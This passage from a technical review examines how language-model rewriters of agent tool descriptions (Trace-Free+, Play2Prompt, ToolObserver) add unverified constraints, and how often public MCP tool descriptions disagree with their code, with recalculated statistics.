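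So the new sentence may well be good advice. Guo and colleagues count it as a correction, but Trace-Free+ wrote it without evidence of how the hosted tool handles addresses. Two calls, one with each version of the same address, would probably have settled the question. People also make encoding mistakes. In the example URL in Walk Score's reference, the address begins "1119%8th" instead of "1119%208th".

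Trace-Free+ may have inferred only part of the rule about `bike` and `transit`. The old note on the address matches the reference word for word, so whoever listed the tool on RapidAPI probably copied the notes on these two parameters as well. The reference's note on `bike` is "Set bike=1 to request Bike Score (if available)." If the old notes were copied, Trace-Free+ took the value "1" from them and added only the claim that "true" and "on" don't work. That claim could be false, because many servers treat any non-empty value as a yes. The error would do little harm here, since an agent that sends "1" gets the score either way.

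The last part of the `format` rule is the least plausible. It implies that the server rejects "xml", which the reference lists as one of the two formats. The reference lists seven status codes, for problems such as invalid coordinates and an exhausted quota, but none for an unknown format. The server may ignore an unknown format and return XML.

A more careful rewriter could have helped the agent just as much while claiming less, for example by writing "Set `format` to json to get JSON." That sentence covers what the agent should send and leaves out the values it doesn't need. The Trace-Free+ description instead includes a claim about what the server rejects, which is much harder to know without calling the server.

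The description also leaves out the limits an agent is most likely to run into. According to the reference, the API covers only the United States and Canada. An address in Paris satisfies both coordinate ranges, so an agent couldn't tell from the rewritten description that it won't work. The reference also shows that some failures return HTTP code 200, which normally means success. The response's `status` field is 1 if the score is there, 2 if it is still being calculated, 40 if the key is invalid and 41 if the daily quota has run out. A program that checks only the HTTP code will treat all four as successes. No parameter schema would contain this information, but a live response with an invalid key would show part of it.

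Guo and colleagues print two more examples, which are harder to check. For a tool that lists a player's trophies in the racing game Trackmania, the original description gave a default limit of 50 results. Trace-Free+ wrote that the limit must be between 1 and 100 and that the server rejects anything else. Many APIs have a maximum of 100, so this is a sensible guess, but nothing in the printed original supports it. Trace-Free+ also added an instruction to get the player's ID from a `/players` endpoint, which the printed original doesn't mention.

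The other example is a tool that returns ranked League of Legends players, and all four of its parameters had blank descriptions. Trace-Free+ filled them in, giving values such as "Gold" and "Diamond" for a player's tier. The game has these tiers, and their names probably came from the model's original training. But knowledge of the game isn't enough to determine whether this server accepts "Gold", "GOLD" or "gold".

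### Coverage is not accuracy

To show that the rewriter had learned general patterns, Guo and colleagues counted how many descriptions of test tools in the media and finance categories contained each of five kinds of information.

| Kind of information | Original | Guidelines only | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use the tool, or not | 3.3% | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| Values that must come from another tool | 0.3% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
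| What the response contains or omits | 11.6% | 98.6% | 27.0% |
| Constraints on a parameter's value | 9.9% | 87.9% | 94.2% |
| Constraints between parameters | 0.3% | 8.5% | 17.1% |

A description counts toward the 94.2% for parameter constraints if it restricts the valid values or structure of a parameter, whether or not the restriction is correct. For example, "The limit must be between 1 and 100" counts even if the server's maximum is 50 or it has no maximum.

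Coverage can even rise when the rewriter has less evidence. In the same count, 89.5% of the descriptions written with rules from traces contained parameter constraints, and the share was slightly higher for Trace-Free+, which had no traces to use. This comparison is weak because all the percentages for the trace-based descriptions are consistent with a sample of only 19 tools. Still, a rewriter that has learned that good descriptions contain limits is likely to include one even without evidence of what the limit is.

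Coverage also counts a description once, however many constraints it has. If a description contains seven inferred limits, each with a 95% chance of being true independently of the others, the chance that all seven are true is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

so three in ten such descriptions would contain at least one false limit. The 95% is invented, because nobody has measured the real figure.

In the row on responses, nearly all the descriptions written from guidelines alone describe what the tool returns. Guo and colleagues explain that the guidelines require a list of output fields taken from the schema. But the prompt they print for Trace-Free+ supplies only a schema of parameters. If the guideline rewriter had the same material, it had no list of response fields to copy, so some of the fields it named may not exist. The category also includes statements about what a tool doesn't return, so the descriptions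 needn't all name fields. Trace-Free+ describes responses in only 27.0% of cases, which makes its descriptions less complete but also gives it fewer chances to make errors like DRAFT's.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Trace-Free+ may sometimes make up constraints for unfamiliar APIs, including value ranges that the server doesn't enforce. They say it is hard to measure systematically how often this happens, and leave that to future work. They also say the inferences in their examples are correct, but they don't report any calls that confirm this, and the Walk Score example is mixed at best.

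Guo and colleagues could have partly checked the limits in the new descriptions. While choosing tools for the study, they had a program call each one and, where possible, record up to three sets of arguments that worked. Any recorded call that breaks a limit in the new description proves that limit false. For example, if a call with `bike` set to "true" had returned a cycling score, the rule about "1" would be wrong. This check couldn't confirm the remaining limits, but it would have given a minimum number of false ones with almost no extra work.

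### Rewriting descriptions from real MCP servers

Hasan and colleagues studied the descriptions that developers had published for agents of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Organisations such as GitHub and PayPal ran 23 of the servers, and the wider community ran the rest. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and an average below 3 counted as a defect, or "smell".

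| Defect | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Limitations not stated | 89.8% |
| No guidance on when or how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Parameters not explained | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Poor balance of examples and explanation | 77.9% |
| Purpose unclear | 56.0% |

Only 2.9% of the tools had none of these defects, and the official servers did no better than the others. PayPal's tool for creating an invoice had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

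Nearly all of these defects are omissions. PayPal's sentence may be true, but it scores badly because it leaves so much out. The three models scored each tool's description using only the description and schema, without the tool's code or any responses, so they could not recognise a well-written falsehood. Under the scoring instructions, descriptions score higher if they state constraints clearly and run to four or more sentences, so a long description full of invented limits could get top marks.

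Hasan and colleagues then rewrote the descriptions of the 202 tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks on 18 real MCP servers. In the first stage, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote them without calling the tools, as EasyTool and Trace-Free+ do. It used the old descriptions and the schemas to expand the purpose, guidelines, limitations and parameter explanations. Hasan and colleagues left out examples at this stage because they expected the model to make them up.

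In the second stage, they wrote at least two tasks for each tool, one meant to succeed and one meant to return an error or nothing, and had an agent carry them out. For the Yahoo Finance share-price tool, they requested a month of Salesforce prices and then a single day's prices. The second request returned no data. GPT-4.1-mini then combined its first draft with the logs of these calls. The finished descriptions are therefore partly based on live responses, mainly in the sections on examples and limitations.

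The same three models scored the new descriptions, and the median for every quality rose to between 4.7 and 5. This is limited evidence of improvement, because GPT-4.1-mini had written the descriptions to satisfy the scoring scheme and was also one of the three judges.

The results on actual tasks are better evidence. Hasan and colleagues report a median gain of 5.85 percentage points in the success rate, which is the midpoint of the four models' overall gains:

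| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Steps, original | Steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 29.44% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.91% | 25.97% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.68% | 25.25% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.58% | 21.21% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

Agents also took more steps, with a median increase of 67.46%. When Hasan and colleagues broke the results down by model and type of task, the success rate rose in 13 of the 24 combinations and fell in four. The largest fall was about nine points, for GLM-4.5 on web searches.

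Some of these differences may have other causes. For the first three models, Hasan and colleagues took the original scores from the benchmark's published results and ran only the new descriptions themselves. They also had to use a different search server, which could explain GLM-4.5's decline. Only Qwen3-Next ran with both sets of descriptions under the same conditions. With the new ones, it completed about 13 more of the 231 tasks and needed fewer steps. Its context window was too small for the full descriptions, so it got a shorter version without the parameter explanations and examples. So the best-controlled comparison supports the gain in success but not the extra steps, which may come from the longer text.

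A shorter version also did well on finance tasks, where GPT-4.1 succeeded 40.0% of the time with the original descriptions, 57.5% with the full rewrite and 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines. Hasan and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two partly to the limitations generated for the share-price tool, which included the remark that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". GPT-4.1-mini's source material apparently contained a conflict, which the model passed on to the agent without resolving it. The percentages fit a set of 40 tasks, in which case the shorter version led the full rewrite by four tasks.

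Hasan and colleagues wanted the new descriptions to be factually consistent, and they sensibly based the examples on real calls. But they didn't check the finished text claim by claim against the code or live responses. They measured its quality with the three judges and its usefulness with the benchmark, and they advise developers to review such text critically before using it.

One sentence they single out as helpful shows why a review is needed. The guidelines for the share-price tool advise agents to set the end date a day later than expected "since the tool returns the previous day's closing price". The advice evidently works, but the reason may be wrong. The tool may instead exclude the end date from its results. A request would then have to end a day later to include the last day wanted, and a request that started and ended on the same day would return nothing, as the Salesforce request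 did. An agent that relied on the stated reason might assign every price to the wrong day.

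## Rewriting tested by tool calls: Play2Prompt and ToolObserver

Play2Prompt and ToolObserver call the tools, as DRAFT does, but they also judge each description by how well an agent performs with it. Such methods would keep the guideline for the share-price tool because its advice works, even though the reason it gives may be false.

### How Play2Prompt makes its own test

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PLAY2PROMPT*, set out to improve tools that come with poor documentation and no examples of use. Without examples there is nothing to test a new description on, so Play2Prompt creates them first. It works backwards, from a call to a question that the call would answer:

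1. A generator model reads the existing documentation and writes a call with realistic values.
2. Play2Prompt runs the call. The generator decides whether the response is an error and, if it is, works out what went wrong and tries again.
3. When a call works, the generator writes a request that a user might make and that needs this call. It then writes an answer based on the response.
4. The generator grades the example from 1 to 3, and the agent attempts the request using the old documentation.

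The score of an example is

*R* = *R*_q + λ*R*_e

where *R*_q is the grade, *R*_e is the agent's performance with a minus sign in front, and λ is 1. The minus sign favours requests that the agent gets wrong, because it has more to learn from those. Play2Prompt writes three variations of each example, keeps the best ones and repeats the process, for at most three rounds. It ends with up to ten examples per tool on BFCL and up to three on StableToolBench.

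Starting from a working call avoids the problem DRAFT had with the John Doe request, for which it had no valid ID. But the generator still has to find a working call by trial and error. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that trial and error fails for tools that need a long ID or a token from another tool.

Play2Prompt then uses the examples as a validation set for the description. The generator is given the agent's errors and the correct calls, writes a critique and produces new versions of the description. The agent retries the requests with each version, and Play2Prompt keeps the version with the highest score.

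In one case, the documentation listed two required date parameters, `start_date` and `end_date`, but the tool's real parameters were `from` and `to`, and both were optional. Over several revisions, Play2Prompt found that requests could succeed without any dates and then found the right names, using evidence that EasyTool and Trace-Free+ would not have had.

### Who writes the answers and who marks them

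In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the generator was a single small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. It wrote the calls, judged whether they had worked, wrote the requests and answers, graded them and rewrote the descriptions. Only the tool's responses and the agent's attempts came from elsewhere.

An error can therefore get into both the examples and the description. For example, the server that accepts requests for up to 100 results has a description that gives the limit as 50. The generator reads the description before it writes any calls, so it asks for 50 results or fewer, and the calls work. It then writes imaginary users' requests to fit those calls, so none of them asks for more than 50. The agent reads the same description and gets everything right. The description gets a perfect score despite the false limit, and no failed call leads Play2Prompt to correct it.

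An error about the response can be even harder to remove when the generator and the agent share it. Suppose a description wrongly calls `first_air_date` the date of an actor's appearance. The generator writes a request asking when Awkwafina appeared on *The Drew Barrymore Show* and gives the programme's start date as the answer. An agent that relies on the description gives the same date. If the description were later corrected, the agent's answer would no longer match the example's, and the score could fall.

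*RubricRefine* (2026) turns tool documentation into a checklist and revises an agent's program until it meets the checklist. Even when the experimenters cut the last quarter of every description, the checklist raised the score from 0.377 to 0.592. But when they replaced the parameter names with false ones, the method copied the false names into the checklist and rewrote correct calls to match them.

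Play2Prompt's preference for difficult examples adds another risk, since an agent will also fail an example whose answer is wrong. Grading is supposed to remove bad examples, but the grading prompt printed in the paper contains only the request, the call and the answer, so the grader can't check the answer against the tool's response. Still, removing the preference lowered success on StableToolBench by 1.5 points for the smaller Llama agent and 1.0 for the larger one.

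### How much the new descriptions helped

In the main results, the agent gets both the new description and some of the examples. Fang and colleagues also tested the description and the examples separately with three of their four agents. The figures are percentages of requests.

| Benchmark | Agent | Original | New descriptions only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Llama 8B | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
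| BFCL | Llama 70B | 90.8 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| BFCL | GPT-3.5 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| StableToolBench | Llama 8B | 55.8 | 57.9 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| StableToolBench | Llama 70B | 63.1 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| StableToolBench | GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 65.9 |

The new descriptions alone added 1.3 to 4.0 points. The examples alone did better in five of the six rows. They are also the best-supported part, since each contains a call that ran, though on StableToolBench some may have run only on the simulator. With both the descriptions and the examples, Play2Prompt beat EasyTool on StableToolBench by 2.8 to 5.5 points across all four agents.

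Play2Prompt also worked well when parameter descriptions were missing. When Fang and colleagues deleted each description with a probability of one half, GPT-3.5's accuracy on BFCL fell from 87.0% to 77.8%, and Play2Prompt raised it to 87.3%.

### Tools that agents have to work out for themselves

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, built a harder test from tools whose descriptions leave out nearly everything. It has three environments:

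- **Function calling.** Each of 150 BFCL tasks comes with a few functions renamed `function_1`, `function_2` and so on. In the hardest version the agent gets only these names. In two easier versions it also gets either a description of each function or the names of its parameters.
- **Chess.** The agent can't choose moves itself. Each turn it picks a tool, which plays a move. In one set, each of four tools plays strongly in one phase of the game and makes random moves in the others. In the other set, three tools play at different strengths.
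- **Search.** Nine search tools each cover a different part of a document collection, and a second version adds a tool that covers all of it. The agent has to answer questions that may take dozens of searches.

Hallinan and colleagues' own method, ToolObserver, learns from traces of whole tasks instead of trying each tool separately. For chess and search, an agent works through a set of training tasks. An editor model, GPT-5, reads the traces in batches of ten, along with the correct answers or a score for the chess position reached, and drafts new descriptions from each batch. In a second pass, it merges the drafts and drops behaviour found in only one or two batches. The agent then repeats the tasks with the new descriptions, for up to three rounds.

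The merging step is a sensible guard against DRAFT's tendency to turn one response into a general rule. However, the same prompt includes an instruction to look for patterns that "weren't explicitly stated in any single response", so the editor could still make up new claims.

For function calling, ToolObserver has no training tasks or correct answers. The agent attempts the request and the editor revises the descriptions based on the trace. They repeat this until the editor makes no change, up to ten times. When the tools started with only anonymous names, GPT-5 completed 80% of tasks using ToolObserver's descriptions, compared with 44% using Play2Prompt's. EasyTool had no text to shorten, and its output had no measurable similarity to the correct documentation.

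Play2Prompt used about 1.7 million tokens on exploration in this version, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver. Across the three versions the ratio ranged from 3.5 to 7.5. But the comparison favours ToolObserver, because it documents the tools while working on the request that will be scored, whereas Play2Prompt documents them beforehand, without knowing the request. Play2Prompt would use fewer exploration tokens per request if many users needed the same tools.

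The table shows GPT-5's results in the other two environments. Elo is a rating of playing strength.

| Task and measure | Correct descriptions | Original | EasyTool | Play2Prompt | ToolObserver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess phases, best tool chosen | 64.4% | 23.5% | 23.2% | 35.8% | 40.1% |
| Chess phases, Elo | 1411 | 728 | 761 | 966 | 1020 |
| Chess strengths, best tool chosen | 100% | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.25% | 29.1% |
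| Chess strengths, Elo | 2341 | 1572 | 1584 | 1622 | 1756 |
| Search, nine tools, correct answers | 22.5% | 18.1% | 18.9% | 17.9% | 21.9% |
| Search, ten tools, correct answers | 27.8% | 21.8% | 17.1% | 15.8% | 22.1% |

ToolObserver did best of the three methods in every row, though with ten search tools it gained only 0.3 points over the original descriptions. With the smaller GPT-5-mini and nine search tools, EasyTool scored 7.1% and ToolObserver 3.2%. Hallinan and colleagues call this a chance anomaly, but the gap is about 29 correct answers out of 747 questions, which is a lot for chance.

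ToolObserver may help less when the tools already have reasonable documentation. In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) ran a reduced version that makes a single pass over existing traces. They tested it on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. With 30 trials per task, it made no statistically significant difference to success in any of the three. It cost between $16 and $49 per set of tools, while their one-pass version of DRAFT cost less than $5. The low token counts on BFCL therefore don't carry over to ToolObserver's batch mode.

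### Whether success shows that a description is accurate

ToolObserver's prompt for function calling instructs the editor to treat a description as accurate if the traces show that "the function was called successfully and produced the expected output". Play2Prompt relies on the same idea when it keeps the highest-scoring version. The chess tools are a good test of this idea because Hallinan and colleagues print both the true descriptions and the learned ones.

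The opening specialist plays a strong move while at least 26 pieces besides the kings remain, and a random legal move otherwise. ToolObserver's description recommends it for "simplified positions, especially endgames", where it moves at random. Perhaps random moves looked harmless in games that were already lost, since the position's score could not fall much further. The description also advises against using the tool in balanced positions, which would include most openings. The full set of descriptions still raised GPT-5's rating from 728 to 1020. The other three were more accurate, and their benefit outweighed the harm from this one.

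ToolObserver makes a different error with the three strength-graded tools. The strongest plays better than the others in every kind of position, but ToolObserver describes it as a defensive specialist and the weakest as good at spotting tactical captures. The prompt asked for situations in which to use each tool, which discouraged the answer "always use this one". With these descriptions, GPT-5 chose the strongest tool 29.1% of the time, less often than random choice among the three would have. Its rating was still 184 points higher than with the original descriptions, presumably because it chose the middle tool more often than the weakest. With Play2Prompt's descriptions, it almost never chose the strongest tool, and its rating was 50 points higher than with the originals.

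Hallinan and colleagues found similar evidence in function calling when they measured how close in meaning the learned descriptions were to the correct ones. When the functions had only anonymous names, Play2Prompt's descriptions were closer than GPT-5's (0.51 against 0.44), but GPT-5 completed far more tasks with its own. Similarity is only a rough measure of accuracy, however. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, adapted Play2Prompt to other BFCL tasks as a baseline for their own method. The adapted version raised success from 41.75% to 46.13%, but the agent met slightly fewer of the tasks' separate requirements on average.

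A false sentence can even cause the higher score. Suppose a hotel search accepts `sort=price`, but a bug drops half of the hotels whenever that option is used, so agents looking for the cheapest room keep giving wrong answers. In response to these failures, a rewriter writes, "Results cannot be sorted by price. Fetch all the hotels and compare them." The first sentence is false, because the server accepts the option and does sort the hotels it returns. But agents now avoid the bug, so their success rate rises, and it would fall again if somebody deleted the false sentence.

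A true sentence, such as "Sorting by price leaves out some hotels, so fetch them all and compare them," would get the same score as the false one. The difference would matter only after the developer fixes the bug. A person or model that reads the true version would know what to test again, but the false version makes the problem look like a permanent feature of the tool, so agents may keep fetching every hotel in Paris to find the cheapest.

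Play2Prompt produced something close to this. An agent was making mistakes with a `year` parameter when requests mentioned a year. Play2Prompt first removed `year` from the description, and later told the agent not to use it. That advice suits the requests in the test, but if the parameter works, it also steers the agent away from `year` when a user needs it.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested more directly whether useful text has to come from correct feedback. They had a model improve its instructions after seeing its answers to science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems, but in some runs they gave it wrong answers labelled as correct. They found no significant loss of accuracy. They think the instructions helped mainly by encouraging general habits, such as reasoning step by step and not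 answering "unknown". In the logic puzzles, "unknown" is sometimes the right answer, so a rule against it could raise the score and still be wrong.

True information can also lower the score. *DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added or removed one kind of information at a time in the documentation of a set of office tools. Success changed by 6.34 points on average, often in different directions for different models. Removing the note on which parameters are optional lowered success for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. A method that keeps whatever scores best would delete this true information for Claude Haiku 4.5 and keep it for the other two models.

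### Sentences that no test call reaches

DRAFT's fifth-round claim that TMDB's responses contain no `success` flag is false only for failed calls. Play2Prompt builds its examples from calls that worked, and its grading prompt gives the lowest grade to any answer that mentions an error. An agent given that description would see a failed call's response only if it made a mistake, so a description containing the claim could easily get full marks. The same is true of most claims a description can make about error messages, quotas and expired sessions.

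Other sentences are testable but rarely come up. If a sentence matters to a share *q* of requests, the chance that none of *n* independent examples involves it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a sentence that matters to one request in 20, that is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 with ten examples, and 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 with three.

So Play2Prompt would miss such a sentence more than half the time on BFCL and about six times in seven on StableToolBench. More examples would help, as long as the generator doesn't take them all from the same description.

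Some claims don't affect whether a call is correct. Faghih and colleagues added a baseless claim of 100,000 users to a tool's description, which made GPT-4.1 choose that tool more often. Play2Prompt's examples involve one tool each, so they can't measure this effect.

A score can also rise while something it doesn't measure gets worse. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested three programs that rewrite prompts to raise a score. On one set of questions, exact answers rose by 21 to 34 points while valid citations, which the score didn't measure, fell by 11 to 42. The new prompts led to longer reasoning, and many responses hit a length limit before reaching the required output. Raising the limit largely eliminated the damage.

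### What this kind of test catches

Testing a description by whether calls succeed works best for catching wrong argument formats. Every call must include the required arguments, so even three example calls will test what the description says about them. If the description has the wrong parameter name, type or date format, the server will often reject the call, and that rejection doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The error message may also contain the correction.

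The clearest evidence comes from the version of BFCL that described each function but not its parameters. OpenAI's models at first completed none of the tasks, because they kept calling the functions without arguments. After ToolObserver revised the descriptions, GPT-5 completed 86%, compared with 95% using the correct documentation. In the version with only anonymous names, agents got 78% of the arguments exactly right with ToolObserver, compared with 45% with Play2Prompt. Arguments count as right only if the agent also chose the right function, so ToolObserver's descriptions must also have conveyed a good deal about what the functions do.

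The test can also expose a false description of a tool's purpose, if choosing that tool makes a task fail. It can expose a stated limit that is looser than the real one, if an example exceeds the real limit. It usually doesn't expose a stated limit that is too strict, such as the limit of 50 results.

Some systems look only for calls that produce errors. *I-PTC* (2026) describes an agent system that searches past traces for API errors and Python error reports, and adds a sentence or two to the description of each method involved. This takes few resources, and each addition is based on a real failure. But it misses silent failures, which produce no error.

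## How often MCP tool descriptions disagree with their code

Comparing a description with the tool's code can expose errors that test calls miss, such as a stated limit that is too strict. In June 2026, Shi and colleagues published such a comparison for 19,200 tools from 2,214 public MCP servers, all written in Python.

They looked for description-code inconsistency, which they define to include undisclosed functions and effects as well as false claims. They count the tool's name and input schema as part of the description.

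### Seven kinds of mismatch

The first four subtypes concern what the tool does, and the last three concern side effects. The examples are all real tools that Shi and colleagues found.

| Subtype | According to the description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed functionality | Asks for the user's approval, then submits an order to the MAX exchange | Submits the order without asking |
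| Undeclared functionality | Echoes a message | Also returns a secret key from the server's environment |
| Misclaimed functionality | Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process some data" | Puts a number and a name into a fixed sentence |
| Resource overconsumption | Sends a document to a processing service and returns the text | Also leaves a JSON file on disk |
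| State mutation | Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |
| Data leakage | Converts a local PDF to Markdown | Uploads the PDF to an outside service |

Only overclaimed and misclaimed functionality necessarily involve a false claim. The other descriptions may be true but incomplete.

Some of the labels depend on how one reads a phrase. The PDF tool's description is "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR." Shi and colleagues take this to mean that the conversion happens locally, and also label it an overclaim. But "local" could describe only the file, in which case the description is true but omits the upload. Another tool, for a database of salaries, is described as a way to "execute SQL queries safely," but its code runs any SQL command it receives and saves the changes. A rewriter might add "safely" just to make the sentence sound better, but an agent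 would read it as a claim about protection.

### How DCIChecker gathers the code

Shi and colleagues wrote a program, DCIChecker, to make the comparison. It first searches a server's code for the places where the developer registers tools. For each tool, it extracts the name, schema, description and entry function, which runs when an agent calls the tool.

The entry function often calls other functions, so DCIChecker follows these calls through the project, down to three levels, and collects the code it finds. It skips common utilities, such as those for JSON or mathematics. It separately lists calls that might have side effects, such as network requests and file operations, with their arguments where it can determine them.

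Three levels of calls are usually enough to cover the project's own code. In 84.5% of the 9,975 tools for which Shi and colleagues report call depth, that code went no deeper than two levels. At the third level, only 4.7% of further calls led to more of the project's own functions.

But the code doesn't always contain the answer. Many tools just pass on the response from a remote API, as this invented one does:

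```python
def get_tv_credits(person_id: int):
    """Get TV credits. Every response includes a success flag."""
    url = f"{TMDB}/person/{person_id}/tv_credits"
    return requests.get(url, params=KEY).json()
```

The sentence about the flag is false, but the function's code doesn't reveal this because TMDB's servers decide which fields to return. A model might detect the error if its training data covered TMDB's API. Otherwise, finding it requires a live response from the API.

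A checker needs to be able to leave cases like this undecided. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can do this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. The program distinguishes three kinds of mismatch: the description conflicts with the code, promises behaviour that the code lacks, or leaves out behaviour that the code has. If the program can't find enough evidence, it returns "unknown". Suppose a skill's documentation gives JSON as the default export format. The program reports a conflict only if it can establish that the code sets a different default and uses it. DCIChecker's final prompt, by contrast, requires a choice between "consistent" and "inconsistent".

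### Two opposite questions

Once DCIChecker has the description and the code, it gives them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two prompts. One describes the model as a specialist in finding consistent pairs, and the other as a specialist in finding inconsistent ones. Both prompts list the subtypes and require a label and an explanation.

If the two labels agree, DCIChecker accepts them. If they differ, even only in subtype, it uses a third prompt to have the model settle the disagreement. This prompt includes both explanations but tells the model to look at the code and description first and to decide whether the alleged problem is real or "a trivial nitpick".

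To test this, Shi and colleagues randomly chose 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it hadn't. Two of them checked each tool independently, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. They found real mismatches in 197 of the 400. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Method | Mismatches found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
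| Consistency prompt only | 93 of 197 | 4 | 47.21% | 95.88% |
| Inconsistency prompt only | 197 of 197 | 53 | 100.00% | 78.80% |
| Both, with arbitration | 192 of 197 | 8 | 97.46% | 96.00% |

Recall is the share of real mismatches that a method finds, and precision is the share of the mismatches it flags that are real. On the same code, the same model missed more than half of the mismatches with one prompt and none with the other.

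The two prompts disagreed about 153 tools. The published figures imply that the arbitration step got 144 of these right, upholding 99 of 104 real mismatches and dismissing 45 of 49 false alarms. So the model could detect most of the mismatches it had just missed when given a specific objection.

Asking a model to check its rewrite with "Does this description match the tool?" is close to using the consistency prompt, and DRAFT's analyzer got much the same question. A better check would also ask for the strongest evidence that the description is wrong, then judge that evidence separately. The 47.21% may overstate the problem for ordinary questions, though, because the consistency prompt told the model that its goal was to find faithful implementations, and Shi and colleagues didn't test a neutral wording.

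Testing a checker only on planted errors can overstate how well it works. Shi and colleagues also had a model create 280 mismatches by altering tools whose descriptions matched their code, and a person chose the best of three versions for each. The consistency prompt alone found 91.79% of these, almost twice the share it found of real mismatches.

### How many tools and servers are affected

Of the 19,200 tools, 17,030 had a usable description. The other 2,170 had none, perhaps because some developers didn't know that the Python software for MCP uses the comment at the start of a tool's function as its description unless they supply one separately. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 11.20% of those with usable descriptions and 9.93% of the total. The 11.20% figure better measures how often descriptions are wrong or incomplete, because a missing description can't disagree with the code.

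Flagged tools appeared in 775 servers (35.00%), but the 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60.30% of all cases. When a server had several flagged tools, about two-thirds of them belonged to that server's most common subtype. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers reuse templates and writing habits from one tool to the next. Finding one overclaim is therefore a good reason to check the server's other tools for the same mistake.

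Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.40% of cases, or about 675 tools. That is 4% of the tools with usable descriptions. The 4% figure is more relevant to false claims than the overall 11.20%, which includes omissions, although counting misclaimed functionality would raise it. Shi and colleagues think many of these descriptions include features that the developer intended to build. A rewriter that works only from the old text would have no basis for removing such a feature, and might well make it more prominent.

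Shi and colleagues compared descriptions with code but didn't trace whether people or models had written either. The 11.20% therefore isn't an error rate for model rewriters, and it can't be used to judge whether they do better or worse than people. That would require running the same check on each description before and after a rewrite, with the code unchanged.

### What DCIChecker missed

The reported recall of 97.46% applies to the 400 tools in the test, not to the whole collection. DCIChecker had flagged half of the test tools, but only about one in nine usable tools in the collection. The test therefore includes about one in ten of the flagged tools but only one in 76 of the unflagged tools, where all the missed mismatches are.

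Scaling up each half separately corrects for this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tools checked by hand | 200 | 200 |
| Real mismatches among them | 192 (96%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Tools in the collection | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Estimated real mismatches | 1,831 | 378 |

DCIChecker's recall over the whole collection is then

1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

so it missed about one mismatch in six, not one in forty. The same correction lowers the consistency prompt's recall from 47% to about 40%. It also raises the estimated number of inconsistent tools to about 2,200, or 13% of those with usable descriptions. The precision of 96% needs no correction, since it depends only on the flagged tools.

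The calculation assumes that the 200 unflagged tools were a random sample of all 15,123 and that the people who checked them made no mistakes. Shi and colleagues don't mention hiding DCIChecker's verdicts from the checkers, who may have been inclined to agree with them. Because the sample contained only five errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is wide, from about 0.8% to 5.7%. That would mean about 120 to 870 missed mismatches and a recall between 68% and 94%, which is below 97.46% even at the top of the range.

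These estimates cover only mismatches a person can see in the code. DCIChecker and the people checking its results could both miss a false claim about a remote API's response.

### Why other counts differ

An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found substantial mismatches in 1,393 of 10,240 MCP servers (13.6%). That is close to the corrected estimate for Shi and colleagues' tools, but the two figures measure different things, because Li and colleagues counted servers and compared the code with repository files such as READMEs. They were looking for hidden behaviour, so they treated promised features missing from the code as "ignorable", and their method therefore misses most overclaims.

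The study's named cases show why it matters whether the README or the tool descriptions are compared with the code. The README for `longport-mcp`, which connects to a trading service, leaves out the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`. This could mislead someone deciding whether to install the server. But if the server offers these functions as tools, an agent will see them in its list, with names that make their purpose fairly clear. The tool descriptions may therefore be fine even though the README is incomplete.

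Wang and colleagues compared tool descriptions with code in 10,831 servers. They report 3,449 servers with a wrong parameter meaning, 931 with undeclared behaviour and 572 with described behaviour that doesn't exist. Undeclared behaviour was more common than overclaiming, the reverse of what Shi and colleagues found for functionality. Part of the difference may come from the method, because Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini list the problems between each description and its code. That request resembles the inconsistency prompt, which wrongly flagged about a quarter of the consistent tools in Shi and colleagues' test, so the 3,449 may be too high. Parameter notes, which DCIChecker doesn't treat as a separate category, may still deserve their own check.

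Wang and colleagues also counted 3,093 cases where the description omits what the tool returns. These are the gaps a rewriter is most likely to fill, and the code may not contain the field names the rewriter needs.

### From a wrong description to a harmful call

Shi and colleagues group the practical consequences into five types: failed tasks, actions the user did not intend, hidden load on the system, loss of privacy, and openings for attackers. They inferred these from the code without running the tools on live systems, so the cases are possible outcomes rather than recorded incidents.

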